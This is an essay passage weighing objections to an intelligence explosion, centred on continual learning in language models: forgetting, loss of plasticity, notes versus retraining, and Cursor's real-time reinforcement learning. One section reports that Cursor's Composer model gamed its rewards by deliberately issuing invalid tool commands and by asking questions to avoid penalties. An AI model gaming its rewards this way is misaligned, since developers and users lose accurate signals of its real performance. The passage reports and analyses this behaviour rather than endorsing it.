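These theories suggest a serious objection to the singularity thesis. If each stage of learning builds the mind that can begin the next, a thousand computers cannot save time by working on different stages at once. Many lessons also require acting in the world, and water pours no faster for a quick thinker. If growing up takes C years of thinking and W years of waiting for the world, a computer that thinks s times as fast needs

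T = C/s + W

years. Suppose a child takes twelve years to reach Piaget's last stage and spends half of that time waiting for the world. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast would still need six years and two days.

This would also slow an intelligence explosion. If every new kind of machine needed at least two years of experience and was twice as capable as the one before, capability could double at most once every two years. Growth could still be exponential, but the doubling time could not keep shrinking.

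Piaget and Fodor were arguing about children, not the singularity, and Carey, Karmiloff-Smith, and Quartz and Sejnowski were also explaining human development. Papert discussed AI as a source of better theories of learning, and his chapter makes no predictions about superhuman machines.

W may be much smaller for machines, which weakens the objection. Part of the wait is biological. Quartz and Sejnowski report that dendrites, the branches through which brain cells receive signals, grow by only 15 to 35 thousandths of a millimetre a day, whereas a computer can add a unit to a network almost instantly. Simulation can shorten the wait further, because simulated water pours as fast as the computer can calculate its motion. A machine could therefore go through the stages in Piaget's order much faster than a human. Many copies could also practise the same stage and pool what they learned. Simulation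 works well for blocks and liquids, but nobody can yet simulate people or living cells accurately enough to replace experience of the real ones.

Machines may not need Piaget's stages. Today's language models learn mainly from text, and the agents that METR tested can write software without ever having handled physical objects. They can skip much of a child's development because the text records what people learned by acting in the world. But text helps only with what people have already discovered and written down. A machine testing a new drug must still wait for patients' bodies to respond, though it can test a new program just by running it. The objection is therefore weakest for software research, where an intelligence explosion would probably begin.

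### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility claim

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) apply a theory of the mind directly to the future of AI. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition of their 2022 book, they argue that AI can never equal human intelligence. Human intelligence comes from the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and they claim that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that runs on a computer. One of their reasons is that complex systems keep producing new elements and new kinds of interaction. This changes the variables themselves, so equations that describe a mind now may later leave out something essential.

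Landgrebe and Smith draw on Walsh's essay *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*. But Walsh expects machines to become more intelligent than people, while they rule out even human-level AI. Smith says in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus.

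Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith show only that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. Changing variables alone don't make a mind impossible to compute, since the growing network gained its new variable, h, by following a rule. Landgrebe and Smith would need a proof like Gödel's, showing that no program could generate the changes a mind goes through.

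Their argument also assumes that building human-level AI requires emulating the kind of system that produces human intelligence. Engineers built today's language models without emulating such a system, and a machine that works differently from a mind might still do the same jobs.

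## Language models that stop changing after training

A language model, unlike a mind, stops changing when its developer releases it. Someone who does a job for six months usually gets better at it, but a model that does the same job ends up with the same weights it started with. Riemer and Peter relied on this difference when they denied that the singularity had begun. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, AI researchers often name continual learning first when asked what is missing. Continual learning means lasting learning from experience after initial training, without losing earlier abilities. If further progress depends on it, the growth curves for AI may be about to flatten.

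### What a correction changes

A language model predicts the next token from its weights, W, and the text it has received so far, x, which developers call the context. Training changes W, but only x changes while people use the model.

Suppose a club's secretary asks a model to draft a letter. The model writes "customers", because that word is common in its training data, and the secretary explains that the club says "members". The model writes "members" for the rest of the session because the correction is now part of the input x. The next day, the secretary starts a new session. The correction is no longer in x and the weights W have not changed, so the model writes "customers" again.

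| Situation | Weights | Text the model receives | Word it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session, before the correction | W | request | customers |
| First session, after the correction | W | request and correction | members |
| New session | W | request | customers |
| New session with a saved note | W | note and request | members |
| New session after retraining on the correction | W′ | request | members |

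The last two rows give the same result by different means. A note works only if the software puts it into the context, while retraining changes the model itself. In Turing's terms, the weights are the machine's table and the context is its tape. A machine with a fixed table and enough tape can imitate one whose table grows, so fixed weights limit a model less than they seem to, if the model can keep good notes and use them well.

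### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

The obvious remedy, to keep training the model on new material after release, often destroys old abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, a tiny network with two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might learn to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. If it is then trained only to answer 3 when the input is (1, 0), w₁ rises to 3 and w₂ stays the same, because the second input is zero. The network now gets the new example right but answers 4 instead of 2 to the old one.

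With weights of 3 and −1, the network would get both answers right, and training on the two examples together would have found those weights. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) noted in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that developers with a lot of new data usually discarded the old network and trained another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, this could cost millions of dollars.

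The paper is about a second problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network that trains for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. In one experiment, networks learned to tell photographs of two things apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair, and so on. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was losing its ability to learn. On early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of test images right. By the 2,000th task, none did much better than a linear network, the simplest kind, and some did worse.

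In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five categories of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first its earlier learning helped, and it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it fell behind, and by the end it was 5% less accurate. A simulated ant-like robot did much worse. Its walking improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. Most units in its network had become dormant, hardly responding to any input.

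Dohare and his co-authors largely prevented this loss of plasticity with continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets a very small share of the least-used units to random starting values. A simpler and older method, a penalty on large weights, kept a network improving over at least 5,000 of the photograph tasks. Loss of plasticity is therefore not inherent in neural networks. The experiments did not include large language models, because a systematic study would have needed too many expensive training runs.

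Researchers have since looked for the cause. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites some papers that point to dormant units and others that point to the curvature of the error that training tries to reduce. Richard Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, now runs Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 results only weakly support this claim, because in the experiment with 100 categories the network kept training on the old categories so that forgetting would not affect the result.

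### The 2025 argument about learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the lack of continual learning would hold AI back for years. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show, and rated them five out of ten on simple jobs such as tidying transcripts. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad at first and became good after he had rewritten a few paragraphs himself. By the next session, the model had lost what it had learned about his taste.

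Patel compared instructions in a prompt to teaching the saxophone by sending each beginner away after a mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong. However good the notes become, nobody plays well on the first try. He thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected AI's usefulness to jump at that point, because copies of a model could pool what they had learned in different jobs.

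The researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They predicted that a new generation of agents would become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) summarises their argument that learning to copy what people already know gives a system no dependable way to discover anything new, and that an agent should therefore try things in the world, see what happens and keep improving for as long as it runs.

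Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Patel's post that people probably learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same for a model. Models were worse at judging their own work and needed many more examples, but he considered these differences of degree and thought both were shrinking. He also thought something else was the main obstacle for most useful tasks. In software, for example, agents could not yet match a person who had three hours. Interconnects went further, arguing that developers only needed to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning.

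Some people at Anthropic were also optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei's view that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems" and the researcher Sholto Douglas's prediction that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In December 2025, Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected companies to release something called continual learning within a year, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. In August 2026 he still described it as something to come.

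### Notes and longer sessions

The easiest remedy is to give the model more context without changing its weights. *When Memories Get Good* proposes long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation as a substitute for learning. Patel describes the most hopeful version of this in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). If a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep all six months of experience in its context.

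Memory is one obstacle. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes, so a context of about 440,000 tokens needs as much memory as the whole model. Training stored what the model learned from 15 trillion tokens in those same weights, which comes to 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less than the context uses. Newer designs compress the context, but a model with no way to discard detail would still need more memory every day it worked.

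Summaries take much less space, but they can leave out important details. Patel reported in 2025 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid improvements that he and the agent had worked out together, because the summary of their session left out the reasons for them.

Notes can still help a great deal. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents with fixed weights that could draw on stored feedback from earlier use. On one run of 23 mostly difficult tasks, with four attempts at each, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts without the feedback and 22 with it. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13 successes to 19. Even with the feedback, both models failed on more than three-quarters of their attempts.

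### Putting experience back into the weights

Patel now thinks the lessons of a session must eventually go into the weights, and he favours a method called on-policy self-distillation. In this method, one copy of the model, the "teacher", has the whole session in its context, and another, the "student", has only the task. The student attempts the task, and training changes its weights so that its prediction for each token moves closer to the teacher's. In the club's case, the teacher has the correction in its context and predicts "members", and training continues until the student does too.

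The method does not need anyone to grade the final result, and it gives the student feedback on every token instead of a single reward at the end. But the student can learn only what the teacher learned during the session. Once the student has made a mistake, the teacher's feedback on later tokens may be of little use, because the teacher would never have produced the text that led there.

Such methods also aim to limit forgetting. Training a model to repeat a transcript word for word changes much in the model that is unrelated to doing the job better. Patel argues that reinforcement learning makes much narrower changes, and *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) cites a paper on why reinforcement learning "forgets less".

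*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several approaches on sequences of tasks in which new subjects appeared and facts went out of date. Methods that rewrite the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning during the sequence was best at learning changed facts, though it easily went wrong when rewards were unreliable. The paper concludes that continual learning involves more than one ability, and that some changes require updating the model's weights while others require only better notes in the prompt.

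At least one company has used this kind of learning in a product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor retrained its model, Composer, on users' behaviour. In each cycle, the company collected billions of tokens from people using the current version, converted their reactions into rewards, adjusted all the weights, tested the result and released it. A cycle took about five hours, so nearly 900 would fit into six months.

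The measured gains were modest. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor reported a larger effect for Tab, an earlier model that suggests code as people type. After similar training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so Tab had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

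Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the rewards. The company had been discarding examples in which the model gave an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer began to give invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it began to ask users questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and his colleagues noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

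Cursor retrained Tab very frequently and gave every user the same new version. Tab did not learn one customer's preferences the way an employee would. Patel attributes this to the amount of data required. Tab learned from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same goal of predicting the edits people would accept. Someone who made 400 requests a day would need about 2,700 years to make 400 million.

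Developers have other reasons not to change released weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of changing them is losing certification, because every benchmark report, safety review and outside approval refers to the old weights. It proposes letting a model learn only within limits that leave the released file unchanged, and it includes a proof that training cannot cross those limits. But if the model's answers change while the file stays the same, it is unclear how far the old approvals still apply.

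In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel adds that users could deliberately teach a shared model something harmful. Separate weights for each user would avoid that but cost far more to run, because large models are efficient only when they answer thousands of requests at once. He estimates that private weights might cost a person a hundred times as much.

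### Progress with fixed weights

The record since 2019 counts against the strong form of the objection. METR's time horizon rose from seconds to as much as 27 hours, and the models' weights stayed fixed during the tests. Patel (2026) points out in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. None of this required lasting change within a single system. Greenblatt was right that other weaknesses mattered more in 2025, at least in software.

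Silver and Sutton's case is stronger if its two parts are judged separately. They wanted machines to learn from experience and to keep doing so for as long as they are in use. Developers have adopted the first part on a huge scale, through reinforcement learning on millions of tasks, but this training takes place before release, mostly in simulated settings. So far, learning from experience seems to have mattered more than continuing to learn after release.

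Earlier in 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but in November he expected it by 2030. He has not given up his diagnosis, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says of GPT-6 that it "can't be my video editor". He changed his forecast because of AI's growing part in AI research. He cites Anthropic's figure that by August Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's research and development work, up from under 1% in February. He argues that if AI can improve the next model, progress as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-6 could take a single year. The improvements could include better methods of learning.

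On this view, the learner is the whole company, including its staff, code, data and AI models. Each model stays fixed, but the company uses it to build a better one. An *AI 2027* co-author had made much the same reply to Patel in 2025. He gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to produce it quickly.

Fixed weights need not slow growth much. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, each twice as capable as the last. Ability then rises in steps, but a system that improved smoothly at the same average rate would never be more than one doubling, or four months, ahead. This assumes that releases keep coming and that developers can get the necessary lessons into the next model. Patel doubts that they do this well at present. He calls it a waste that companies learn so little from deployment, which reveals the mistakes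 a model makes in real jobs.

### Projects nobody can run twice

The approach that succeeded in mathematics and programming may not work everywhere. Patel argues that a task must be easy to repeat as well as easy to check. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program and compare their attempts. Checking whether an agent has bought the right item from an online shop is also easy, but a real shop will block a thousand agents that try the same purchase. Developers therefore have to build copies of websites, which Patel thinks is one reason AI has been slow to master ordinary computer use.

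Starting a business or fighting a lawsuit is harder still. The result may take months or years, partly depends on luck, and comes only once. A thousand agents each running six-month projects would produce 2,000 results in a year, each from a different project. Cursor found its rewards noisy even with billions of tokens for every update.

Patel suggests that a model might practise in simulations it builds for itself, which he calls dreaming. The EfficientZero system probably plays an unfamiliar Atari game better than a human beginner after two hours with the real game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for each real step. But an Atari game is far easier to simulate than a market or a courtroom.

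He also imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work with someone for a week, receive a thumbs up or down, and update its weights with what it learned if the week went well. Jackson and his colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, since users will judge a finished result. That helps only if users can tell good work from work that just looks good. Composer exploited flaws in its rewards within a short exchange, and a week gives a model far more opportunity to do so. It is still unclear whether a model trained on weekly approval, or a fixed model with excellent notes, could run a year-long project well.

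AI research falls between programming and business, because most experiments can be repeated but choosing which ones to run takes judgement. METR found models weaker at such judgement. Cindy Wu objected that much of the work is defining a measure that a model cannot cheat. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. If he is right, companies can keep improving the next model without first teaching the current one to learn on the job.
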